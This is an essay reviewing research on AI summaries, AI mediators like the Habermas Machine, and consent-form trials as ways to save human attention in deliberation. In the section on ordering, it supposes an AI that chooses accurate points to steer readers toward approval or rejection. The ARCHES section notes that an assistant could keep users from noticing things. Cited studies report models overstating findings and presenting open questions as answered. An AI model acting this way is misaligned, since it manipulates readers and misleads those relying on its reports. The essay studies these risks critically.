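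If Boyd is right, the length of a good summary depends on the reader. Someone who has spent years on the transplant list may need only a paragraph where a newcomer needs a chapter. People could also learn once how the arguments on a subject fit together, and then need much less attention for each decision. This has two limits. Boyd says that the girl would lose her understanding if she stopped trusting her mother, and the same is presumably true of understanding that depends on trusting an AI. And Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that first-hand experience, which no summary can supply, is important to moral understanding.

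### Conclusions, procedures and proxies

People can also have good reasons to endorse the procedure that produced a conclusion without having worked through the conclusion themselves. A resident who did not attend a trial may endorse trial by jury because she knows that juries hear both sides and that the defendant can appeal. She might even think the jury got it wrong and still want the verdict to stand. Endorsing the procedure can therefore give her a reason to accept the verdict as binding, but it doesn't mean she endorses the verdict itself.

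To make a decision, people often need only good reason to trust the procedure that produced a set of conclusions, and checking the procedure can take much less time than working through every conclusion. Suppose an AI-run procedure will settle 200 planning disputes, and a resident would need 30 hours to work through each one, or 6,000 hours in all. Studying the procedure for 60 hours and working through ten of its decisions in full would take 360 hours, about a seventeenth as long.

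But the procedure itself needs checking. If people rely on a second procedure to check the first, the second needs checking too, and so on. Caleb Biddulph raises a version of this problem in the comments on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), which is about how humanity should prepare for its largest decisions. He writes that even a slow process that includes many viewpoints "is just another reflection process", and that it could arrive at values its participants would have found terrible. He suggests not pursuing any one set of values too far, and starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

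People can also stop the regress by comparing a procedure's results with cases they have worked out for themselves. If full study supports the ten planning decisions, that is some evidence for the other 190. If one looks wrong, residents can fix the procedure or reconsider the case. They don't need to prove that the procedure is reliable before they start, provided they can withdraw their consent later.

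I would not put too much weight on ten cases, though.

A procedure that gets one decision in ten wrong would still pass ten such checks 35% of the time. The cases that residents can work through also tend to be easier, so a good record on them may not carry over to hard ones. The evidence goes out of date if the operator replaces the AI model that runs the procedure, which could happen every few months.

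A proxy has more freedom than a procedure, because people choose it for its judgment and can't say in advance how it will decide. Boyd distinguishes credit for working something out from credit for picking the right person to listen to. Someone who chooses a proxy carefully earns credit for the choice, and can endorse that choice without endorsing everything the proxy concludes.

Two of Sliwa's examples show when relying on someone else's judgment goes wrong. Anna wants to be polite but often misjudges tone, so she asks a friend whether her emails sound rude. Maria has no confidence in herself and leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Anna still has her own standard, which her friend helps her meet, whereas Maria has given up deciding. The same difference could arise with an AI representative, an agent that holds a record of one person's views and takes part in deliberation when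 that person is absent. A user who asks it to argue for later buses because she works nights can tell if it has argued for something else, but she has no such test if she just asks it to decide.

### Sensitivity and stability

Whether people endorse a conclusion, a procedure or a proxy, their approval should depend on what they are approving. One standard is sensitivity, which is how much less likely a person is to approve something flawed than something sound. Another is stability, which is whether the person would still approve after reading and thinking about it more fully. An approval can meet only one of these standards.

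Suppose a town council is deciding whether to close a small branch library and use the savings to keep the main library open in the evenings. Dana, a council member, reads a two-page AI summary covering costs, loans and travel times. She checks the figures and would have sent the plan back if it had counted any savings twice or understated the travel times. The figures are right, so she votes yes. Later she reads sixty letters from residents, many of them older people who rarely borrow a book but come to the branch every day for company. Dana realizes that she cares more about this than about evening hours, and wishes she had voted no.

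Her approval was sensitive, since she would have caught a bad plan of the kind she was looking for. But it was unstable, even though the plan itself need not be flawed, because another member could read the same letters and reasonably still vote yes. The summary was arguably flawed for leaving the letters out, but expecting a sensitive reader to notice the omission asks a lot of someone with only two pages in front of her. Approval can also be stable without being sensitive. A colleague who signs everything unread may, by luck, approve a plan that he would still support after a month of study.

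A group can test whether its members' approvals are stable without everyone doing the full reading. Suppose 100 people approve a plan after reading for three hours each, and 20 of them, picked at random, go on to read for the full 30 hours. The total is 840 hours instead of 3,000. If a fifth of the 100 would change their minds after the full reading, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 does. With only five such readers, the group would see no changes about a third of the time.

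More reflection is not always better. Sliwa points out that people who worry about their own bias can't count on further thinking to be less biased, and may argue themselves out of good advice. A stable belief can also be false. Biddulph imagines someone who spends a hundred years factoring a huge number and finds only 2 and 7. A stranger then supplies another factor, which checks out. Next the stranger hypnotizes him into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and he thanks the stranger for that too. Another commenter objected that a number's factors don't depend on how anyone looks for them, while values may have no right answer apart from what people conclude on reflection. In either case, a belief has to survive reflection that the person would accept as fair to count as stable. This rules out the hypnotist but leaves much else open to dispute.

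### Who decides what comes first

Even fair reflection may reach different conclusions depending on where it starts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley either by switching it onto a track where it kills one person, or by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People were more likely to judge the two actions morally equivalent if they read about the footbridge first, according to their later paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist* (2015).

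The philosophers were no more resistant to the effect of order than anyone else. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports results of 54% with one order and 73% with the other for philosophers, and 50% and 75% for those with PhDs in ethics. The order also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, including the Doctrine of Double Effect, which roughly holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. That is more worrying than a changed judgment about one dilemma, because people apply principles to later decisions. Still, these were brief puzzles about imaginary cases, and people may hold steadier views about matters they know well.

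Biddulph expects the same problem on a much larger scale. Someone who sets out to learn everything relevant to ethics must start somewhere, perhaps with world history or Eastern philosophy, and what they learn first affects how they see the rest.

This gives whoever writes the summary considerable power. Suppose there are 40 accurate and relevant points about the library, and the summary has room for six. There are 3.8 million ways to choose them and 720 ways to order each choice. An AI that could predict a reader's reactions might find one version that gets the plan approved and another that gets it rejected, both without a false sentence, so checking the facts wouldn't protect the reader. It takes experiments to measure how strongly real summaries steer people, and AI's influence on moral views might last. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), researchers built one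 model to argue from duties and another to argue from consequences, and tested whether the effects on people persisted for weeks.

Groups can detect ordering effects without giving anyone more to read by showing half the readers the points in one order and half in another. With 100 people in each half, a gap as large as the one among philosophers would be hard to put down to chance. This test can't reveal a point that both versions omit, so it would help to let opponents of the plan choose some of the six points.

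### Can tools keep understanding up to speed?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines AI-assisted deliberation as helping people reflect on information and reach decisions that they "reflectively endorse". In one example, the head of a law firm skims a long email and misses the last line, in which a company she would like as a client asks whether she is interested. Her assistant guesses that she overlooked it and asks her to read it again. She does, and suggests a meeting. The assistant prevented a mistake by directing her attention to one line, and it left the decision to her.

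To do this, the assistant needed some idea of what she tends to miss, and a less honest assistant could have used the same knowledge to keep her from noticing something. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this risk and suggest that developers may need a working definition of "misleading". Such a definition is hard to write, because one that covered only false statements would classify neither version of the library summary as misleading. Critch and Krueger also worry that people who rely on AI to help them think may come to trust each other less.

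In his October 2025 talk, Stuhlmüller, the head of Elicit, said he wants such tools soon because many people expect only six to twelve months between AI doing AI research and superintelligence. One of his examples is a system that answers questions such as what would happen if California tried to secede with a table of outcomes and their probabilities. Clicking an entry brings up the quotation behind it. Another tool would show, next to a person's name on social media, how reliable their past claims have been.

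Both tools would make checking faster, and so probably make approvals more sensitive for the same number of hours. They do less for stability. A track record can help people decide whom to believe about the cost of a library, but no comparable record shows who has been right about how much company matters. Stuhlmüller also thinks getting people to use the tools may be the most important part of the work.

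### Would more time be enough?

Dai doubts that a shortage of thinking time is the main problem. He thinks the idea of a long reflection, in which humanity would take its time working out what is ultimately of value, wrongly suggests that people mostly need to think more, or need AI to help them think. He lists eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI assistance. For example, people have no workable moral framework and are bad at philosophy without realizing it. Much of their morality is a competition for status, and flattery or a plausible-sounding argument can easily mislead them. He therefore proposes a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity would slowly try to repair these flaws, possibly without success.

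If Dai is right, faster reading and better summaries could bring overconfident people to their conclusions sooner. Some of his evidence is weak. He cites the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of people overestimating their philosophical and strategic competence, but one commenter replied that it looks more like fraud and bad incentives. The same commenter thought the real bottleneck was coordination between people. The point about manipulation is harder to dismiss, given how easily the order of two puzzles swayed professional philosophers.

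The philosopher Toby Ord, who set out the long reflection in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, replied in the comments that he agreed with much of this and saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. A long reflection would include repairing people's abilities and learning what science makes possible. Both men take hope from humanity's moral progress over the centuries. Ord thinks humanity would ideally have a few thousand more years, and that people should delay superintelligence in the meantime and rely on narrower, safer tools such as theorem provers.

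Ord and Dai disagree about the order of events. Ord would deal with the most urgent dangers to humanity's survival before reflecting. Dai believes that humanity won't be secure until the correction is largely finished, because flawed people could drift into a dead end or become overconfident and stop too early. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Three thousand years of progress gives that view some support, but nobody in those years faced AI systems that could tailor arguments to each reader. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another problem with Ord's order. Removing nearly all such dangers would require large, irreversible decisions about matters like global governance, and the reflection was supposed to inform those decisions.

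The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects to the whole idea of a long reflection, which he notes supporters have proposed could last anywhere from centuries to a million years. He argues that many small, local choices often add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, so preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People would grow used to a static world in which they mainly discussed values, and if ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress might damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

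Ord calls this a straw man, because he would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. His reply answers the charge that he would freeze everything, but it doesn't fully address the point about small choices. If ordinary change continues, society could become very different before the reflection is over, without anyone having chosen it.

The same problem comes up when people divide a much smaller attention budget. If Hanson is right, choices that are each easy to reverse could together change a town for good. A council with 300 hours for 100 decisions, five of them irreversible, might reasonably spend 30 hours on each of those five, on the grounds that later reflection can correct the others. That would leave about an hour and a half for each of the other 95, but nobody would have spent any time considering them as a whole.

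## Experiments on what readers learn from AI summaries

A council member with an hour and a half for each decision will probably read a summary, increasingly one written by an AI. For her approval to mean much, the summary has to be faithful to the full document, she has to understand it, and she should make the same decision she would have made after reading everything. Evidence about one of these conditions is easily mistaken for evidence about another, even though a reader can misunderstand an accurate summary or understand a misleading one.

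### Are the summaries faithful?

Scientific papers make a good test because their authors usually say how far a result applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that left out a limit on whom or what a result covered, restated a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one paper, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 omitted the doses and the 26 weeks. It called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, a claim of safety that was not in the paper's conclusion.

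Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries.

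This test is strict, since someone who reads that a treatment "lowers" a risk instead of "lowered" it may not form a false belief. Experts also wrote the newsletter for other experts, and a university press office would probably have exaggerated more. But leaving out the 26 weeks matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for years of treatment.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during a model's training may prefer confident ones, so the model learns to leave out qualifications. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found another possible cause in the models' own judgments. The models rated unqualified scientific statements higher than lay readers or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while people clearly did not.

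Nobody seems to have rerun the 2025 test on current models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) comes closest. The researchers gave seven systems questions that required reading many sources, then compared the main conclusions of each report with the documents it cited. One AI agent collected passages that supported a conclusion, another collected passages that limited or contradicted it, and an AI judge scored the conclusion from 1 (fair) to 5. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the set of questions, 23–32% of conclusions by OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 were materially misleading by this measure, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

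The exact percentages depend on how strict the AI judge was, and an agent told to look for contrary passages will usually find some. The ranking is still informative. Claude models did best in 2025 but ranked only in the middle here, so a model that does well on one kind of summary may not do well on another.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI answers about news. In mid-2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Bad sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Some small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. For example, Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal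 to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling them.

The BBC also compared its own share of the answers with those from a similar test six months earlier. The proportion with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. Inaccuracy fell less, from 31% to 25%.

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The best four got over 90% right. This was an easier test than the EBU study's, because the chatbots only had to pick the right date or place from a list, not give a balanced account. Scores fell by 16–17% on average when they had to answer in their own words. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right article, and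 chatbots that found it usually answered correctly. Accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model, when a question contained a subtle false assumption. A reader who only half remembers a summary could easily introduce one.

Error rates in medicine look much lower, partly because researchers often count errors by the sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The hallucination rate, meaning the rate of content with no basis in the original, was 1.47%, and the omission rate was 3.45%. Clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors fell at random, a 50-sentence note would have a 52% chance of containing at least one hallucination and a 28% chance of containing a serious one.

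Newer studies don't show a clear trend, because they cover other tasks. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* counted 134 errors in 20 notes that an AI had rewritten for patients, and 19 of the 20 contained speculation. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, doctors who checked AI summaries of phone calls about transferring heart-attack patients were more positive. They often praised the summaries for leaving out irrelevant information, and noted missing details more often than plain mistakes. Several times, though, a summary recorded a drug as given when the caller had said it was ready or under consideration.

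### True sentences, wrong message

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view that summarization is largely solved, which some researchers hold because readers often prefer AI summaries to human ones. People who write summaries often add background on purpose, and common tests count that as fabrication, which makes AI summaries look more faithful by comparison. An AI judge may also favor its own style.

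Checking a summary one sentence at a time can also miss omissions that reverse the meaning of the original text. For *SciZoom* (2026), two researchers checked 223 AI-written statements about the contributions of scientific papers against the papers themselves. They found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't show whether the statements together give a fair account of each paper.

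Suppose a health authority tests a new booking system at ten clinics. Waiting times fall by ten minutes at eight and rise by ten minutes at the other two. Those two are large hospitals that treat 70% of the patients, so the average patient waits four minutes longer. An AI summary reports that waiting times fell at eight clinics out of ten, that staff found the system easy to learn and that it cost less than planned. All of this is true and the sources support it. A reader who assumes that the summary would have included any major drawback will conclude that the trial succeeded, yet an evaluator counting omissions would find only one.

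Singha Roy and colleagues found a real case in a report on ways of generating images. The report concluded that one approach looked more promising than the one behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and cited a paper in which human raters preferred the newer system. But a table in the same paper shows that the newer system scored lower than a Stable Diffusion model on another test. The citation was genuine, but the report's conclusion didn't reflect the paper's mixed evidence.

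Models can make this kind of mistake even when they can work out the right answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six leading models on 40 research questions that nobody had studied. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied when asked separately, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The answers made open questions sound partly answered and overstated what related papers had established. For each of the other five models, the gap was at least 30 percentage points. When someone had studied the question, the models correctly said so 88–100% of the time.

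Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers. The more capable models judged more accurately, but what they reported differed more from what they had judged. Better models may therefore make fewer factual errors without giving readers a more accurate overall picture. The bias is also a problem for deliberation, where the most important thing to know is often that nobody has the answer yet.

### Does a summary leave readers with less?

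Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either an AI's synthesis or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Those who used AI reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in their advice. Their advice was sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. These differences held even when both groups had seen the same core facts.

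Melumad and Yun think the reason is that web searchers have to find the information and put it together themselves. This explanation counts against the suggestion by Enríquez and colleagues that AI should handle access to information and leave the thinking to people. If finding and comparing sources is part of how people come to understand a subject, removing that work saves less attention than it seems to.

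However, the comparison was between a synthesis and a search, not a summary and a full document. Someone who reads all of a 200-page proposal doesn't have to find or combine the sources either. Sparse, unoriginal advice is also an imperfect sign of poor judgment. A council member needs to notice when a budget counts the same savings twice, which she can do without having anything original to say about libraries.

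Researchers tested shorter medical consent forms long before AI could write them. People who join a clinical trial are supposed to understand what they are agreeing to, but the forms run to thousands of words. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave each of 334 American adults one of three forms for the same stroke-prevention trial. One was a real 21-page form. The researchers rewrote it as a 14-page version in simpler language, with tables and timelines, and as a three-page version based on a template from the US drug regulator. Participants imagined they were patients considering the trial and answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

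| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Estimated reading time (minutes) | 31 | 17.5 | 6 |
| Average score | 66% | 79% | 69% |
| Correct on the most common risk | 31% | 68% | 57% |
| Correct on randomization | 57% | 74% | 71% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Likely to join | 29% | 19% | 19% |

The 14-page version did best, but its advantage over the 21-page original can't be attributed to length alone, because it also had simpler words and a better layout. The 14-page and three-page versions are easier to compare, because both used simple language and tables. Cutting 14 pages to three lowered scores by ten percentage points and saved about eleven minutes. For someone who has only six minutes, the three-page version is the best choice, as its readers scored at least as well as people who had the full 21 pages.

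Participants' sense of how well informed they were was no guide to what they had learned. At least 93% in every group felt well informed, including the group in which fewer than a third could identify the drug's most common risk. Council members asked whether they have understood a summary will presumably also say yes, even if they have not.

Other trials suggest that shortening consent forms is usually harmless and sometimes helps. The largest, *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017), covered more than 4,000 people at 154 sites in 21 countries and found no difference in comprehension between the two forms. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes two smaller studies in which people retained or understood more from a simplified form. In one, the original form required a university graduate's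 reading level, and the simplified form required a sixth-grader's.

These results are encouraging for saving attention, but much of what people cut from consent forms was repetition and legal text. A document without padding would be harder to shorten. The professionals who wrote the short forms also took care and knew which facts a patient needed, whereas an AI summarizing a new planning proposal has to work out which facts matter to residents.

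A short text may also go unread. *Interactive Informed Consent* mentions an emergency-department study in which 1,312 people agreed to take part after a research assistant described it aloud. Only 53% read the two-page form at all, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. In another study, at hospitals for US veterans, 28% of patients with signed consent forms on file did not know they were research subjects.

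### Would readers have decided differently?

Consent trials can also show whether a shorter text changes what people decide. In the study by Emanuel and colleagues, where the choice was hypothetical, 29% of those who read the long form said they would probably join, compared with 19% in each of the other groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 103 to 124 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real one. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* reports on people making a real choice about whether to join a genetic study. The short form compared favorably with the standard one on almost every measure, including how much people remembered and how many consented.

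Similar consent rates don't show that each person would have made the same choice with either form. If the short form's omissions switch one person in ten from no to yes and another one in ten from yes to no, the consent rate stays the same while a fifth of the decisions change. There is also no right answer to whether a healthy adult should join a reasonable trial, so these studies don't show whether readers of the short form would have spotted an unreasonable trial.

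A better experiment would include proposals that deserve rejection. Suppose researchers write a 20-page plan in two versions, one sound and one with a serious flaw that a careful reader would find. An AI summarizes both, and nobody tells it about the flaw. Four groups of people each read one of the four texts and vote. The results might look like this:

| | Approve the sound plan | Approve the flawed plan | Sensitivity |
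|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| AI summary | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

An experiment with only the sound plan would have found no difference between summary and full text. With both plans, 100 people per group would be enough to detect a loss of sensitivity this large, but detecting a loss of ten points would take about 600 per group. The researchers would also need a range of plans and flaws, because an AI may consistently mention cost overruns but leave out legal problems.

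Researchers could measure stability by having the summary readers read the full plan and vote again. Some people change their minds whatever they read, so the full-text group should also vote twice. If 15% of the summary readers switched and only 5% of the full-text group did, roughly one in ten of the summary readers' votes would have depended on reading the shorter text.

### What makes summaries safer to rely on

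In the 2025 tests, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled when Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Among summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, the number with broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, although it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning down the randomness of a model's wording cut the odds by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change that setting.

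Zyskind had more success by changing the procedure. He asked the model separately whether the question was open, checked each cited paper against its full text, and built a fixed answer from the results instead of letting the model write freely. Astra then clearly reported open questions 95% of the time, up from 8%. This suggests that whoever commissions a summary of any kind could ask the AI separately what the main conclusion is, how certain it is and what counts most against it, and put those answers at the top.

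It might also help if the AI read its sources in full, which Singha Roy and colleagues found can reduce misleading conclusions. Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it was one of the two best systems in their test, so careless reading can't explain most of the difference between systems.

Links to sources are a limited safeguard because few readers use them. In one experiment, Melumad and Yun used a version of ChatGPT that added web links to its answers. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any, and their knowledge was still shallower. Melumad explains on PsyPost that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to dig deeper. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a similar proportion outside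 the laboratory, with one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links.

Layered documents, which put a short summary above the full text, have the same problem. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who got a summary attached to a consent form routinely ignored the form. The summary therefore has to be good enough to stand alone. Links and full texts are still worth providing, because if one reader in a hundred follows them and finds a serious omission, she can tell the others, provided she has a way to reach them before the vote.

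Quizzing readers would at least give evidence of what they understood, rather than their own opinion of it. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomized trials, including quizzes with feedback, longer conversations and multimedia. A quiz can reward memorizing the answers, and it covers only what its author thought important. If the AI that wrote the summary also writes the questions, readers could get full marks without learning about the two large hospitals.

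A second summary, written by an opponent of the proposal, would address that more directly. Singha Roy and colleagues already use an agent that searches the sources for evidence that limits or contradicts a conclusion, but they use it to score reports, not to inform readers. If its three best findings appeared next to the original summary, reading them would take a minute or two. In the clinic example, an opponent would almost certainly have mentioned the 70% of patients who might wait longer. But opponents may exaggerate too, and readers would then need a way to tell which side is misleading them.

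## Experiments with AI mediators and AI debates

An opponent of a proposal can point out what a summary leaves out, but someone still has to decide whether the opponent is right. Researchers have tested two ways for AI to organize a disagreement while people judge it. In the first, an AI mediator turns many people's views into statements, which the same people then judge. In the second, AIs debate each other before a human judge. The theorems about debate assume a judge who reliably checks one small step. The judges in these experiments were mostly paid participants from online platforms, who usually spent a few minutes on each question.

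### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK. A typical group had five members, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other. A round went like this:

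1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings, in which every member's vote counts equally. The voting rule keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
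5. The members read the leading statements and rank them, and this real vote picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank those too, and everyone finally chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

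The critiques seem to have mattered. Depending on the cohort, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received their critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher. Someone ready to endorse any fluent paragraph would have had no reason to prefer either version, so this is some evidence that approval depended on the content of the statements.

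The groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one cohort the proportion of unanimous groups went from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when 372 other people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the shift apparently came from reading a proposed common position. The effect may not depend on AI, because groups converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement won.

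The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to a numerical comparison of the wording. However, the majority gained members more often than the minority did, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26%.

### Whose time did it save?

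A round took about 15 minutes. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. If a human mediator took four minutes over each of two statements while the members waited, the round would last 23 minutes. The machine would therefore make the round about 1.5 times faster and free the mediator to do something else, but members would spend the same time reading, writing and ranking.

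In a group of five, the machine does not even save much reading. The other four opinions total about 260 words, which takes just over a minute to read, and two of the machine's statements together are about as long. In a group of 1,000, each person would need four and a half hours to read everyone's opinion, but still only half a minute to read one group statement. An AI mediator can therefore save a great deal of attention in large groups, but Tessler and colleagues tested it only in small ones.

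Fifteen minutes is also very short compared with other organized deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, studies briefing materials, discusses the issue, questions experts and then answers the survey again. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes such polls in six middle-income countries. An AI-assisted platform ran the video discussions, managing the queue of speakers, nudging people who hadn't spoken and stepping in when someone was uncivil. Each participant still spent about ten hours, 40 times as long as a round with the Habermas Machine.

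Much of the difference comes from leaving out the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies normally include. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual assembly without them, in which 200 people representative of the UK population covered nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. These are large shifts given that participants received no evidence beyond what other members mentioned. The AI mediator doesn't check facts either, so a false belief that most members share could easily end up in the group's statement.

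### Participation, equality and deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among democratic goals: participation by many people, an equal voice for each, and careful deliberation. A national vote gives millions of people an equal say, but many will have thought little about the question. An online forum lets anyone join the argument, but the loudest or best-organized users may dominate it. A deliberative poll gives its members equal time and good information, but it is expensive to run with more than a few hundred people.

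*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) examines how far the Habermas Machine could ease this trilemma. The system looks most promising for widening participation, since current language models can process thousands of short opinions at once. But someone who reads a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions can't easily tell whether it reflects them or includes views that nobody expressed.

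The paper's proposed remedy is to build the statement in layers. A thousand residents form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine writes a statement of the common ground at each table. It then does the same for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the ten clusters together. A resident could follow the process by reading the ten opinions at her table, the ten table statements in her cluster, the ten cluster statements and the final statement. If the statements are as long as those in the experiments, she would read about 3,300 words, which takes 14 minutes.

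But a minority's objection could be lost before it reaches the higher levels. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and sit at 50 different tables. Each table might reasonably leave out a point that only one member in ten raised, and the machine would then have no record at the higher levels that 50 people had raised it. Keeping a count of the points dropped at each table would help. The paper calls for tests of the layered approach in real settings.

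Equality depends on the model that predicts people's rankings, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The paper suggests showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes. To improve deliberation, it suggests an AI that answers factual questions or helps people work out what they think. These ideas are sensible, but they would all take more of the participants' time. If 1,000 people deliberate for ten hours each, they spend 10,000 hours in total, compared with 250 hours if they deliberate for 15 minutes each. So far, the Habermas Machine has made wider participation practical mainly by reducing how much each person deliberates.

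### What does endorsing the statement show?

The machine selects statements that it predicts people will endorse, so a high endorsement rate is stronger evidence that its training worked than that the statements are accurate or wise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several related criticisms, including Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that a statement can describe several positions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a continuing disagreement.

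Participants write their opinions in private, so it is hard for them to judge whether the account is fair. A member can see whether a statement reflects her own view, but she can't check what it says about the other four and has to trust the machine. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices, such as how the system ranks statements. People who think of an algorithm as neutral may trust it more than they would a human mediator who made the same choices.

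A good test would be to include a statement that misreports two members' opinions and count how many of the other members still endorse it. I expect most would. Letting members read a random sample of the original opinions would be an easy safeguard.

Later experiments with AI in groups have had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people had to pool what they knew to find the best candidate, a task with a right answer. An AI that facilitated the whole group brought out the decisive facts better than AI help for individual members or no help. Even so, only half of the groups it facilitated had two or three members who ended up with all the facts that made the best candidate stand out.

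*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways AI can help people who disagree with the majority. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, minority members felt less isolated and more satisfied. When the AI reworded views that minority members had submitted privately, those members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The majority discounted the reworded messages as machine-written, so the members who had submitted them felt ignored. Giving minority opinions more weight in a text, as the Habermas Machine does, therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who hold them feel heard.

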